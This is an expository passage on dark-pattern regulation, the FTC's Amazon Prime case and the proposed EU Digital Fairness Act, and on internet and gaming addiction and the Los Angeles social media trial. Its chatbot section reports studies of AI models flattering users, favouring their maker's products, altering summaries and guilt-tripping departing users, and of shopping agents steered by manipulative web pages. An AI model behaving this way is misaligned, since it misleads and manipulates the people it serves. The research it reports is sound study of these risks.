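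California's law does not cover the shoes, because it concerns consent to the use of personal data. Its main sanction is that an agreement a company obtains through dark patterns does not count as consent. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar classify its definition as one that involves the designer's intent, perhaps because it refers to an interface "designed or manipulated" with a certain effect. Under the state's later, clearer regulations, intent is a factor, but an interface can be a dark pattern without it.

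Article 25 of the DSA does not cover the shoes either. It applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and leaves out practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. But the Amsterdam court relied partly on Article 25 when it ordered Meta to remember users' choice of feed. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for breaching Article 25 by selling the blue tick, which had once marked verified accounts, without properly checking who the buyers were. The Commission objected that users could no longer easily judge whether an account was authentic, and it did not have to prove that any user had lost money.

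American law would cover false scarcity in selling shoes without using the term "dark pattern". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has long had the power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. False scarcity is a straightforward case of deception if it is likely to affect what reasonable customers buy. Unfairness is harder to prove because the agency has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, and weigh that injury against any benefits.

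The FTC's largest case of this kind concerned Amazon Prime, a paid subscription that includes fast delivery. In June 2023 the agency sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people without their consent and then made it hard for them to cancel. According to the complaint, cancelling required four pages, six clicks and 15 options, and Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. The FTC described these designs as dark patterns, but it also relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires companies selling subscriptions online to disclose the terms before taking billing details, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel.

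In September 2025, days before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled a few days into the trial without admitting wrongdoing, so the jury never decided the more disputed claims, including whether "Iliad" was illegal. The company agreed to pay $2.5 billion (a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds), to provide a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling easier.

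The settlement also had to identify the victims, which Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment could not do. People who had joined Prime through one of the disputed sign-up screens would receive money automatically if they had used no more than three Prime benefits in a 12-month period. Low use is a plausible sign that someone never wanted a subscription, but this group will include some people who signed up willingly and forgot about it. People who had used Prime somewhat more could file a claim if they said that they had joined by accident or had tried and failed to cancel.

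### The proposed European blacklist

The EU's main law against false scarcity claims such as "Only three left" is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans misleading and aggressive practices in general and blacklists specific ones, but legislators wrote it before most of today's online designs existed. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would repeal the directive and move its substance into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can still change or reject the proposal.

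Article 10 would prohibit traders from running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the wording resembles the DSA's, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. A breach also seems easier to prove. Article 25 of the DSA refers to an interface that deceives, while Article 10 would require only that it is likely to, so an experiment like Luguri and Strahilevitz's might serve as evidence even if no customer came forward.

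The authority would need no experiment to enforce the blacklist, a new part of Annex I that lists digital practices that are unfair in all circumstances. This is a per se prohibition, meaning that the authority has to prove only that the trader used the practice. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, counts ten entries, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. A leaked draft also had ten, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). Citing Euronews, Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, says these included false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, gave the example of a false claim that only five items were left, according to Ströbele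 Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* ("How the EU wants to protect consumers on the internet").

Some entries on the blacklist need more evidence than others. A false stock claim is a lie, and few people would demand an experiment before banning it. Repeated requests and complicated refusal processes can be truthful, so the case for banning them rests on their effects. There is good experimental evidence for the effects of obstruction. Somebody must also decide how many requests amount to nagging, just as researchers had to decide how often a child must be mistreated to count as bullied.

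The Commission could add practices to the list or change its entries by delegated act, a rule it adopts itself that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. At present only a new EU law can change the blacklist. The EU treaties forbid delegated acts on the essential elements of a law, and there will probably be arguments over whether new per se prohibitions are essential, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops.

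If the Commission can add practices to the blacklist, it is especially important to know what evidence it would need to do so. Under a general ban, the authority has to argue about a practice's effects in each case, whereas a blacklist settles that argument when the practice is added, and a trader with a harmless version of the design cannot reopen it.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for serious cross-border infringements. Before the proposal appeared, the law firm Freshfields argued that lists of today's designs may soon be outdated, that new rules could conflict with Article 25 of the DSA, and that prescribing designs would halt the rapid experiments through which digital services improve. The delegated power partly answers the first objection. The third is less convincing for fake notifications, since it is hard to see which improvement depends on them,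 but more convincing against a vague general ban.

The possible conflict with the DSA looks real, because each law appears to defer to the other. Article 25 of the DSA gives way to the 2005 directive, and the proposal would have references to that directive read as references to the DFA. But the DFA is supposed to give way to the DSA where they overlap, according to *Digitalregeln* (2026), a collection of German scholars' reactions by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues. Parliament and the Council could resolve this with a sentence or two. In the same collection, the law professor Christoph Busch says that the new rules seem to fit well into existing law and calls the proposal the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years.

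Other critics think the proposal is too weak. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk*, published by a network of digital rights groups, asked for a blacklist and also a "grey list" of practices that would count as unfair unless the company proved otherwise. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, also argued for shifting the burden of proof, because a company can hide an unfair practice in the architecture of its service. A grey list would suit designs such as countdown timers, which may or may not be honest, because the company has the relevant data. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* ("Five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a slouch of a law"), complains that the Commission treats several problems too gently, including addictive features, which companies could keep on by default as long as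 users could switch them off.

Another dispute is about whom an interface must be likely to deceive. EU law usually considers the effect on the average consumer, but applies a more protective test when a practice targets vulnerable people. The proposal would extend vulnerability to people in a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues approve of recognising personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to pressure, and the gravity requirement could exclude many such people.

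Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission's impact assessment for the law estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer detriment, including the value of lost time. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from BEUC, the main European federation of consumer organisations, puts the annual financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more. The Commission's figure is larger even though it covers only the harm that the law would prevent, so the two figures cannot measure the same thing. Lost time probably explains part of the gap, and its value depends on how much an hour of a consumer's free time is assumed to be worth.

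The Commission expects the law to cost businesses €678 million a year, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Digitale Fairness*, which would make the benefits about 20 times the costs. Even if the benefit estimate is several times too high, the law as a whole could be worthwhile. But the estimate covers everything from subscriptions to influencer marketing, so it is poor evidence for banning any one of the ten dark patterns.

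### Dark patterns in chatbots

In 2025 Esben Kran and colleagues applied the term to language models with DarkBench, a benchmark of 660 prompts, 110 for each of six categories:

- Brand bias means favouring the developer's own products, for instance when a user asks which chatbot is best.
- User retention means encouraging a sense of friendship, for instance with a lonely user.
- Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs.
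- Anthropomorphism means suggesting that the model has human experiences, such as a favourite food.
- Harmful generation means producing harmful material, such as misinformation, when a user asks for it.
- Sneaking means changing the meaning of a text that the user wanted summarised or reworded.

They gave the prompts to 14 models from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three language models then judged whether each answer contained the dark pattern being tested. On average 48% did, with a range of 30% to 61% across models. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots.

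Brand bias fits Brignull's idea well because the user wants honest advice and the company gains from a slanted answer. User retention can also fit, if the model's friendliness keeps people talking longer than they meant to. Sycophancy is more doubtful because a model may learn it from people rating agreeable answers highly, without any designer wanting to trick them. In that case it would not count under definitions that require intent, though it can still mislead people and later research treats it as a psychological risk.

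Harmful generation does not fit the category of dark patterns. A user who asks for a fake news story and gets one has done what they meant to do, and the victims are other people. The output may be dangerous, but calling it a dark pattern is concept inflation, which makes the category worse at separating manipulation from other faults.

Gray and colleagues used "sneaking" in 2018 to mean hiding or delaying information that matters to the user, such as a fee that appears only at the end of a purchase. In DarkBench it covers a summary that changes the original meaning, which may be a mistake that benefits nobody. Sneaking is also DarkBench's most frequent category, and without it the average score would fall from 48% to about 42%.

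Julian De Freitas and colleagues stayed closer to the original idea in a 2025 study of 1,200 farewells in six popular companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. In 37% of cases, the chatbot responded to the goodbye with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by as much as 14-fold. Because a person who says goodbye has stated an intention to leave, the researchers could measure whether the design worked against it.

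Dark patterns can also manipulate AI agents, which now browse and buy on people's behalf. *DECEPTICON* (2025), by Phil Cuvin and colleagues, tested agents on 700 web tasks containing dark patterns. The designs steered the agents to the wrong outcome in over 70% of the tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. In another 2025 study, by Devin Ersoy and colleagues, a single dark pattern succeeded against agents about 41% of the time. Models have changed since these studies, but shops can also adapt their designs.

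The DFA proposal includes rules for shopping agents, which Busch says are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. These rules cover the agent, but the dark pattern may be on the shop's page. Article 10 protects consumers from deception, but a consumer who sends an agent to buy shoes never sees the page. A court might still decide that the purchase distorts the consumer's economic behaviour. That question need not arise under the blacklist, because a false claim that the shoes are almost sold out is false whether a person or a program reads it.

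## Problematic internet use: from parody to diagnosis

The first diagnostic criteria for internet addiction were written as a joke. In March 1995 Ivan Goldberg, a New York psychiatrist, announced a support group for people with "Internet Addiction Disorder" and listed what he called the official criteria. *Mensaje de Ivan Goldberg* ("Message from Ivan Goldberg") (Goldberg, 1995) required three of seven symptoms within 12 months for a diagnosis. One symptom was spending a great deal of time on activities such as buying internet books and trying out new browsers. The signs of withdrawal included dreams about the internet.

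Goldberg was mocking the rigid checklists of the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. Colleagues replied that they had the disorder, and hundreds of other self-declared addicts came forward, according to Harvard Magazine's *Cyberholics Anonymous* (1997). Goldberg kept objecting and told the Daily Bruin (1998) that the internet was "about as addictive as work".

By 1997 McLean Hospital in Massachusetts had a clinic for computer addiction. Its founder, Maressa Hecht Orzack, and others guessed that 4% of the roughly 20 million Americans then online, or about 800,000 people, might be addicted. They based the guess on rates of alcoholism, so it contained almost no information about the internet.

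Many researchers now prefer the term "problematic internet use", which covers use that a person struggles to control and that causes distress or interferes with work, school or relationships. The new name reflects doubt about the diagnosis. The Hospitalist's *Time to log off* explains that researchers had come to think the condition resembled an impulse-control problem more than drug dependence.

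### A questionnaire borrowed from gambling

Kimberly Young, an American psychologist, studied internet addiction in earnest. The DSM had no entry for the internet, so Young looked for the closest disorder it did contain and settled on pathological gambling, since gamblers don't take a drug either. As Young (1999), in *Internet Addiction*, explains, she adapted the gambling criteria into eight yes-or-no questions in 1996. They ask whether a person:

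- is preoccupied with the internet
- needs more and more time online to feel satisfied
- has repeatedly failed to cut back
- feels restless, moody, depressed or irritable when trying to cut back
- stays online longer than intended
- has jeopardised or risked losing a relationship, a job or an opportunity
- has lied to hide how much they use the internet
- goes online to escape problems or a bad mood.

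Anyone who answered yes to five or more questions counted as addicted, unless a manic episode explained the behaviour better. Young took this cut-off from the gambling diagnosis, which required five criteria out of ten.

Every question counts equally, and only the sixth is directly about serious damage. A student who had just bought a modem in 1996 might think about the internet all day, spend more time on it each week, fail to cut back, stay up later than planned and log on to forget a bad day. That student would answer yes to five questions, even if their marks and friendships were fine.

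Young acknowledged that the scale's construct validity needed further study. *More on Internet addiction*, a 1998 critique, points out that most of Young's material came from people who had chosen to answer a web questionnaire. It adds that, of those Young interviewed, 52% were in recovery programmes for other addictions and 54% had a history of depression. Such a sample can't show how common internet addiction is, and makes it hard to distinguish a new disorder from the ones these people already had.

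Researchers nevertheless adopted the questionnaire widely, and Young later published a longer, 20-question version. The questionnaire was easy to adapt to new technologies. In one study described in *Online Social Networking and Addiction*, a researcher reworded Young's questions to fit Xiaonei, a Chinese social network, kept the cut-off of five, and classified 34% of 335 students as addicted.

### How many people are addicted?

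Scientific American's *Internet Addiction* reports that researchers have used at least 18 different tests of internet addiction. The published prevalence estimates it lists include 2% for Norway, 18.3% for England and from under 1% to over 8% for the United States. Among adolescents in China and South Korea, estimates range from 2% to over 35%. Some of the variation must be real, since these countries differ in how many people are online, but a good deal of it comes from the tests and their cut-offs.

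The Bergen scale for Facebook, which Cecilie Schou Andreassen and colleagues published in 2012, shows how much depends on the cut-off. It has six questions, one for each part of a model of addiction that the British psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed in 2005:

- salience, when an activity dominates a person's thoughts
- tolerance, the need for more and more of it
- mood modification, using it to change how one feels
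- withdrawal, feeling bad without it
- conflict with other people or other parts of life
- relapse after trying to stop.

People answer six questions by rating how often each applies to them, from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). Under a lenient rule, a person counts as addicted if they give at least a 3, meaning "sometimes", on four of the six. A stricter rule requires at least a 3 on all six. Other researchers add up the points, and *The Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale* gives two cut-offs for problematic use, a total above 12 or above 18. Somebody who answers "rarely" to five questions and "sometimes" to the sixth scores 13, which is above the lower cut-off.

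In 2021 Cecilia Cheng and colleagues pooled studies of social media addiction from 32 countries and grouped them by how strict their criteria for addiction were. The average prevalence was about 5% with the strictest criteria, 13% with intermediate ones and 25% with the most lenient. The samples in the three groups also differed, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap.

### Addicted to friends

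Liam Satchell and 11 colleagues in Britain tested the template by applying it to socialising with friends, which hardly anyone considers a disorder. They took questions from four published scales for problematic social media use and replaced "Facebook" or "social media" with "spending time with friends". *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)* (Satchell, Fido and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting 37-item scale, which includes statements such as "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends".

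The researchers recruited through British universities, and 807 people completed the questionnaire. Under the lenient rule, adapted to require a score of at least 3 on 19 of the 37 statements, 558 people (69%) counted as addicted to their friends. Only five people (0.62%) did when the researchers required at least a 3 on every statement.

The scale performed well by the usual standards. People who took it again four weeks later got similar scores, and the statements fell into three recognisable clusters. High scorers spent more time with friends and took more risks with their health. Makers of addiction scales cite the same kinds of evidence to support their scales' validity, but this evidence can't show that high scorers are ill, because a scale for ordinary sociability also produces it.

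But the 69% exaggerates the problem with the original scales. The middle answer on the friend scale was "neither agree nor disagree", which is easier to choose than "sometimes" for someone with no strong view. The rule was also looser, requiring 19 of 37 statements, just over half, rather than four of six questions, or two-thirds. A two-thirds rule would have required 25 statements. The average and spread of the answers suggest that roughly 36% of the sample would have met it, which is still an absurd share of people to call addicted to their friends.

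Griffiths and other defenders don't seem to have replied to the friend scale directly, but they have answered similar criticism. When other researchers criticised Griffiths's work on "selfitis", an obsession with taking selfies, he replied in *‘Behavioural addiction’ and ‘selfitis’ as constructs* that some of their assertions were "arguably unfair, misguided and/or not stated in context". Griffiths has long held that a healthy enthusiasm adds to a person's life while an addiction takes away from it, and that a true addiction has all six components. This is a good defence of the strict rule, which required a 3 on every statement and found almost no friend addicts, but it doesn't help the many studies that used the lenient rule.

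Researchers also disagree about whether the six components belong together. Fournier, Schimmenti and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing the components model of addiction*, found that the components did not form a single construct, and that salience and tolerance were unrelated to symptoms of mental illness. Amendola, in *A reply to “Further evidence for the bidimensionality of the components model”*, analysed the Bergen scale's structure with another statistical method and concluded that it does measure a single construct. Even if that is right, the construct could be enthusiasm for social media rather than addiction.

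In *Gaming and Social Media Addiction in University Students*, signs of heavy involvement were common among students who met the criteria for addiction, but most students with those signs did not meet the criteria. Signs of harm were rarer, and students who had them usually met the criteria. Some of this pattern arises because the same signs counted towards the diagnosis, but it still suggests that a scale should give more weight to harm than to heavy involvement.

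Griffiths lists scales that use the six components to measure addiction to exercise, work, YouTube, Tinder, shopping and love. Researchers have since adapted older addiction scales to measure dependence on chatbots.

### The narrowing to games

Psychiatrists were more selective than the makers of questionnaires. Konnikova's *Is Internet Addiction a Real Thing?* recounts that in 2008 the psychiatrist Jerald Block urged the American Psychiatric Association to include internet addiction in the next edition of the DSM. DSM-5, published in 2013, included only "internet gaming disorder", in an appendix of conditions that needed more research. The World Health Organization (WHO) also first looked at the internet and electronic devices in general, then focused on games. In May 2019 its member states adopted the 11th revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), which includes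 "gaming disorder" as a full diagnosis and came into force in 2022.

| Sign | Young's questions (1996) | DSM-5 | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Counts | Counts | Not included |
| Needing more time | Counts | Counts | Not included |
| Withdrawal | Counts | Counts | Not included |
| Failure to control or cut back | Counts | Counts | Required |
| Loss of other interests or activities | Not included | Counts | Required |
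| Continuing despite harm | Not included | Counts | Required |
| Deceiving others | Counts | Counts | Not included |
| Escape from a bad mood | Counts | Counts | Not included |
| Risking a relationship, job or opportunity | Counts | Counts | Covered by impairment |
| Significant impairment in daily life | Not included | Inferred from the other signs | Required |
| Number needed | Five of eight | Five of nine | All that are required |

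Young's fifth question, about staying online longer than intended, has no separate row because ICD-11 treats it as part of impaired control. ICD-11 normally requires the pattern to last at least 12 months, though a doctor can diagnose a severe case sooner.

The impairment requirement matters most. A teenager who plays for 30 hours a week and does well at school does not have gaming disorder under ICD-11, while one who plays less but drops out of school because of gaming may. The psychiatrist Henrietta Bowden-Jones makes the same point about football in the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *When the fun stops* (2018), saying that five hours a day would be fine for a child who still did their homework and went to school, but not for one who missed a year.

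*Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder* (Darvesh, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2020), a review for the WHO, covered research published up to July 2018. It found no studies of the prevalence of gaming disorder under the new ICD-11 definition, and 160 studies of the DSM-5 version, which had used 35 different methods to identify cases. Estimates for the general population ran from 0.21% to 57.5%, too wide a range to be useful for planning a health service. A later analysis by Matthew Stevens and colleagues (2021) put the worldwide figure at about 3%, or 2% when they counted only studies with more careful sampling.

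### Evidence against need

In 2017, before the WHO made its decision, Espen Aarseth and more than 20 other researchers published an open letter against the diagnosis. They argued that the research was poor, that experts did not agree on the symptoms, and that the description was too close to those of gambling and drug addiction. They also feared that the diagnosis would stigmatise millions of healthy players. In 2018 Antonius van Rooij and colleagues, including many of the same people, added that nobody had shown that gaming caused the problems. People might, for example, be playing to cope with depression or loneliness.

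Many clinicians disagreed. In *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (2018), Rumpf, Achab and colleagues cited growing demand for help. The number of specialised services for internet-related disorders in Germany had quadrupled between 2008 and 2015. In Hong Kong, requests to one group of hospitals for help with excessive gaming had risen by over 60% in a year. They argued that a diagnosis would allow doctors to train, insurers to pay and researchers to compare treatments, and that leaving it out would harm patients more than including it would harm healthy players.

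These figures show that people were suffering and wanted help, but not that they had a distinct disorder. Demand can also rise because clinics open or newspapers run stories about addicted children. Clinicians see only people who seek treatment, so they may overestimate how often heavy gaming ends badly. Bowden-Jones, who supported the diagnosis, expected fewer than 1% of people to have it.

Rumpf and colleagues have a better answer to the argument that heavy gaming is a way of coping with other problems. They note that the DSM classed drug and alcohol disorders as secondary to other conditions until 1980. A person may start drinking because of depression and still become dependent on alcohol, and doctors then treat both. By the same reasoning, gaming can begin as an escape and become a problem of its own. This shows only that such a progression is possible, and researchers would have to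 follow players over time to find out how often it happens.

Each side also accused the other of bias. Rumpf and colleagues observed that many of the critics came from fields such as media psychology and game design, and warned that the games industry could use their arguments as tobacco companies had used friendly experts. Some critics attributed the decision partly to political pressure from Asian governments, according to Psychiatric Times' *Gaming Addiction in ICD-11*. Neither accusation is strong evidence about whether the disorder exists.

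Much of the disagreement is about how health systems pay for care. Van Rooij and colleagues thought clinics could help people with gaming problems without diagnosing them, as bereavement services do for grieving people. Rumpf and colleagues replied that bereavement services deal with sudden crises, and that insurers may refuse to cover a problem without a recognised diagnosis. In countries where insurers require one, the gaming diagnosis could be useful even if its boundaries are wrong.

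### What later research found

In 2021 Jesús Castro-Calvo and colleagues asked 29 international experts to rate the proposed criteria for gaming disorder in several rounds, a method known as a Delphi study. The panel doubted that tolerance and gaming to escape a bad mood could separate a disorder from a hobby. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel agreed on the validity of every ICD-11 criterion except the loss of other interests, which can happen for many reasons besides gaming.

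A wider group of experts was less sure. When Christopher Ferguson and John Colwell surveyed 214 scholars in 2020, about 61% agreed that pathological gaming could be a mental health problem, 57% supported the WHO's diagnosis and 50% thought the DSM-5 criteria were valid. The University of Jyväskylä's *Five-step Guide for Media and Journalists Who Write about Gaming Disorder* also puts expert support for using the diagnosis at roughly half.

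Musetti and colleagues describe a study in which 60.4% of people diagnosed with gaming disorder had a different diagnostic status a year later. Loss of control and loss of other interests, both of which ICD-11 requires, were the least stable criteria. A short-lived problem can still be serious, but the word "addiction" suggests one that lasts. However, the sample included many mild cases, which probably come and go more than severe ones.

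Ferguson and colleagues examined 3,034 adolescents in Singapore and concluded that gaming problems were better understood as a result of other conditions, especially mood disorders and ADHD. Brain research gives the diagnosis some support, because people with gaming disorder show patterns of brain activity similar to those of people with gambling and drug problems. But the studies' methods vary so much that their results are hard to combine, and similar brain activity does not show that gaming has damaged someone's life.

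More recent reviews have not settled the matter. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* found no standard measures, and most of the evidence came from studies that questioned people only once, which can't show whether gaming or depression came first. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* notes a lack of rigorous long-term data on whether these conditions last and how much they impair people. It cites a five-year study in which excessive behaviour was often temporary.

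### Gaming curfews

South Korea restricted children's gaming before either diagnosis existed. From November 2011, its "shutdown law" barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. The rule was in a part of the youth protection law on preventing "internet game addiction", but it applied to every child under 16, whether or not they had a problem. The government needed only the player's age and the time to apply it, not a questionnaire or a cut-off score.

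In a 2018 paper, Jiyun Choi and colleagues used national surveys of adolescents from 2011 to 2015 to see whether the law had worked. They reported no meaningful lasting effect on internet use, internet addiction or hours of sleep. The law did not apply to most mobile games, and children could log in with a parent's details. South Korea abolished the law at the start of 2022, though parents can still ask companies to limit a child's playing time.

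China went much further, also citing addiction. In November 2019 it limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays, with a ban between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Like the Korean curfew, these rules restricted players' hours, while later lawsuits and design rules in other countries targeted the features that keep people playing.

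David Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the 2019 rules with records of about 7 billion hours of play. They counted play as heavy if an account was active for more than four hours a day, six days a week, and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. The records did not show players' ages, so the much larger number of adults could have hidden a fall in heavy play among children. The study also covered only part of the games market and could not test the stricter limits of 2021.

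In November 2022 China's official games industry association reported that gaming addiction among minors had been "basically solved", because more than 75% of them played for less than three hours a week. The rules allowed roughly three hours, so the figure is evidence that most minors were obeying them. But a diagnosis of gaming disorder depends on impairment, which hours of play do not measure.

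## Addictive design: from a disorder of users to a fault in products

Addictive design is, roughly, anything in an app or website that keeps people using it longer than they want to. The usual examples are infinite scroll (a feed that loads more posts whenever someone nears the bottom), autoplay, notifications that prompt people to return, and personalised ranking, which picks the posts most likely to keep a particular user on the app or site. Researchers who study internet addiction look for a disorder in the user, whereas critics of addictive design say the fault is in the product.

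The idea that addiction can be a fault in a product comes partly from research on casinos. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), the American anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll described how manufacturers of slot machines in Las Vegas adjusted everything from the seats to the speed of play to keep people gambling. Critics of social media made similar arguments about feeds, and some blamed platforms' business models. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that addictive features follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. In May 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, blamed "business models that treat our children's attention as a commodity" (Malay Mail, 2026).

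Lawsuits are easier to bring when they blame the product rather than a disorder in the user. Although ICD-11 includes gaming disorder, no diagnostic manual lists social media addiction, so a plaintiff who relied on that diagnosis would first have to persuade a court that the disorder exists. Suing a company for careless design avoids this problem, because the plaintiff has to prove carelessness and an injury, and the injury can be one that psychiatrists already recognise, such as depression. If a law bans a feature outright, enforcement is easier still, because regulators only have to check whether the app has it.

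A claim that infinite scroll is harmful needs evidence of cause and effect, whereas a doctor can diagnose gaming disorder without knowing what caused it.

### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known test of the argument was a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff was Kaley, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She said that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine and had become addicted, and that her mental health had worsened as a result. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial for undisclosed sums, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

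Section 230, an American law passed in 1996, protects platforms from liability for what other people post on them. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and the companies repeatedly objected that the evidence was really about content. Design and content are hard to separate, because an endless feed would not keep people awake if the posts were dull.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl made three important decisions before the trial. In 2023 she dismissed the product liability claims, reasoning that the platforms were not "products" in the legal sense, but she allowed a negligence claim. Kaley's lawyers therefore had to show that the companies had been careless, which strict product liability would not have required. In September 2025 Kuhl largely rejected the companies' attempts to exclude the plaintiffs' scientific experts. California judges must exclude expert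 opinions that are speculative or rest on unsuitable material, but leave juries to choose between competing experts. That November she let Kaley's case go to trial, because a jury could reasonably find that design features had harmed Kaley.

These decisions did not mean that Kuhl thought the science was settled. The experts she admitted could still be wrong, and the jury also heard from the other side.

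Internal documents were a large part of the evidence. In one exchange, a Meta employee called Instagram a drug and said the staff were "basically pushers". Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, also cited Project Myst, a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. He said Meta learned from it that parental controls made little difference and that children who had been through trauma or stress were especially vulnerable.

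Documents like these are good evidence of what a company knew, which matters a great deal in a negligence case, but they are weaker evidence of its product's effects. An employee who compares Instagram to a drug has not measured what it does to users. An experiment is more informative, and court filings in a separate federal case described one in November 2025. In Project Mercury, a Meta study from 2020, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs accused Meta of burying the result. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

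The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether each company had been negligent and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. In California, a substantial factor must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause. Jurors need only find both points more likely than not. Meta blamed Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it was not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

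On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation, holding Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard of proof than the rest of the verdict required.

In June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). A judge can set aside a jury's verdict only if the evidence could not support it, so her refusal does not mean she would have reached the same verdict. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. Both were to file detailed arguments later, probably including one based on Section 230. The $6 million award is not final while the appeals are pending, and appeals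 of this kind often take more than a year.

The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, but it provides little evidence of how often social media harms people. The jurors considered one person's history, and they could find for her without agreeing on which feature had harmed her.

A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had also found against Meta and set a penalty of $375 million. Both juries found that Meta had wronged young people, but New Mexico's prosecutors had sued under a consumer protection law, and much of their case concerned sexual exploitation on Meta's platforms and what the company had told the public about safety. The New Mexico verdict is therefore weak evidence that infinite scroll or autoplay is harmful.

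### Paying people to stop

Economists have tested, without diagnosing anyone, whether social media is addictive. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song examined whether using an app today makes people use it more later, and whether people use it more than they would like.

About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. On average they spent around two and a half hours a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group to cut down for three weeks, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. Their use was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes below it in the three weeks after that. This suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

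Another randomly assigned group got a tool for setting their own daily limits but was not paid to use less. They cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People with perfect self-control would gain nothing from such a tool.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then used an economic model to estimate how much people would use these apps if they had no self-control problems. They concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or about 45 minutes a day for the average participant. The figure is higher than 16% partly because, in the model, each day's excess use also strengthens the habit.

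The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the experiment covered only adults during the lockdowns of spring 2020, when people had little else to do. Still, the estimate measures addictive design better than a questionnaire does, because it compares what people do with what they would choose for themselves. It doesn't show that the extra time makes anyone ill.

Other experiments have tested how leaving social media affects mental health. In 2018 Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed up an hour a day and improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A much larger study before the 2020 US election included roughly 20,000 Facebook users and 16,000 Instagram users. Those who left for six weeks reported a better emotional state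 than those who left for one week, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

Smaller trials give mixed results. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who also studies gaming disorder, pooled 27 social media experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed very short experiments with longer ones. People who quit social media for a day may feel worse because they miss it, while those who quit for several weeks have time to feel better. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues analyzed ten studies of complete abstinence in 2025 and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction.

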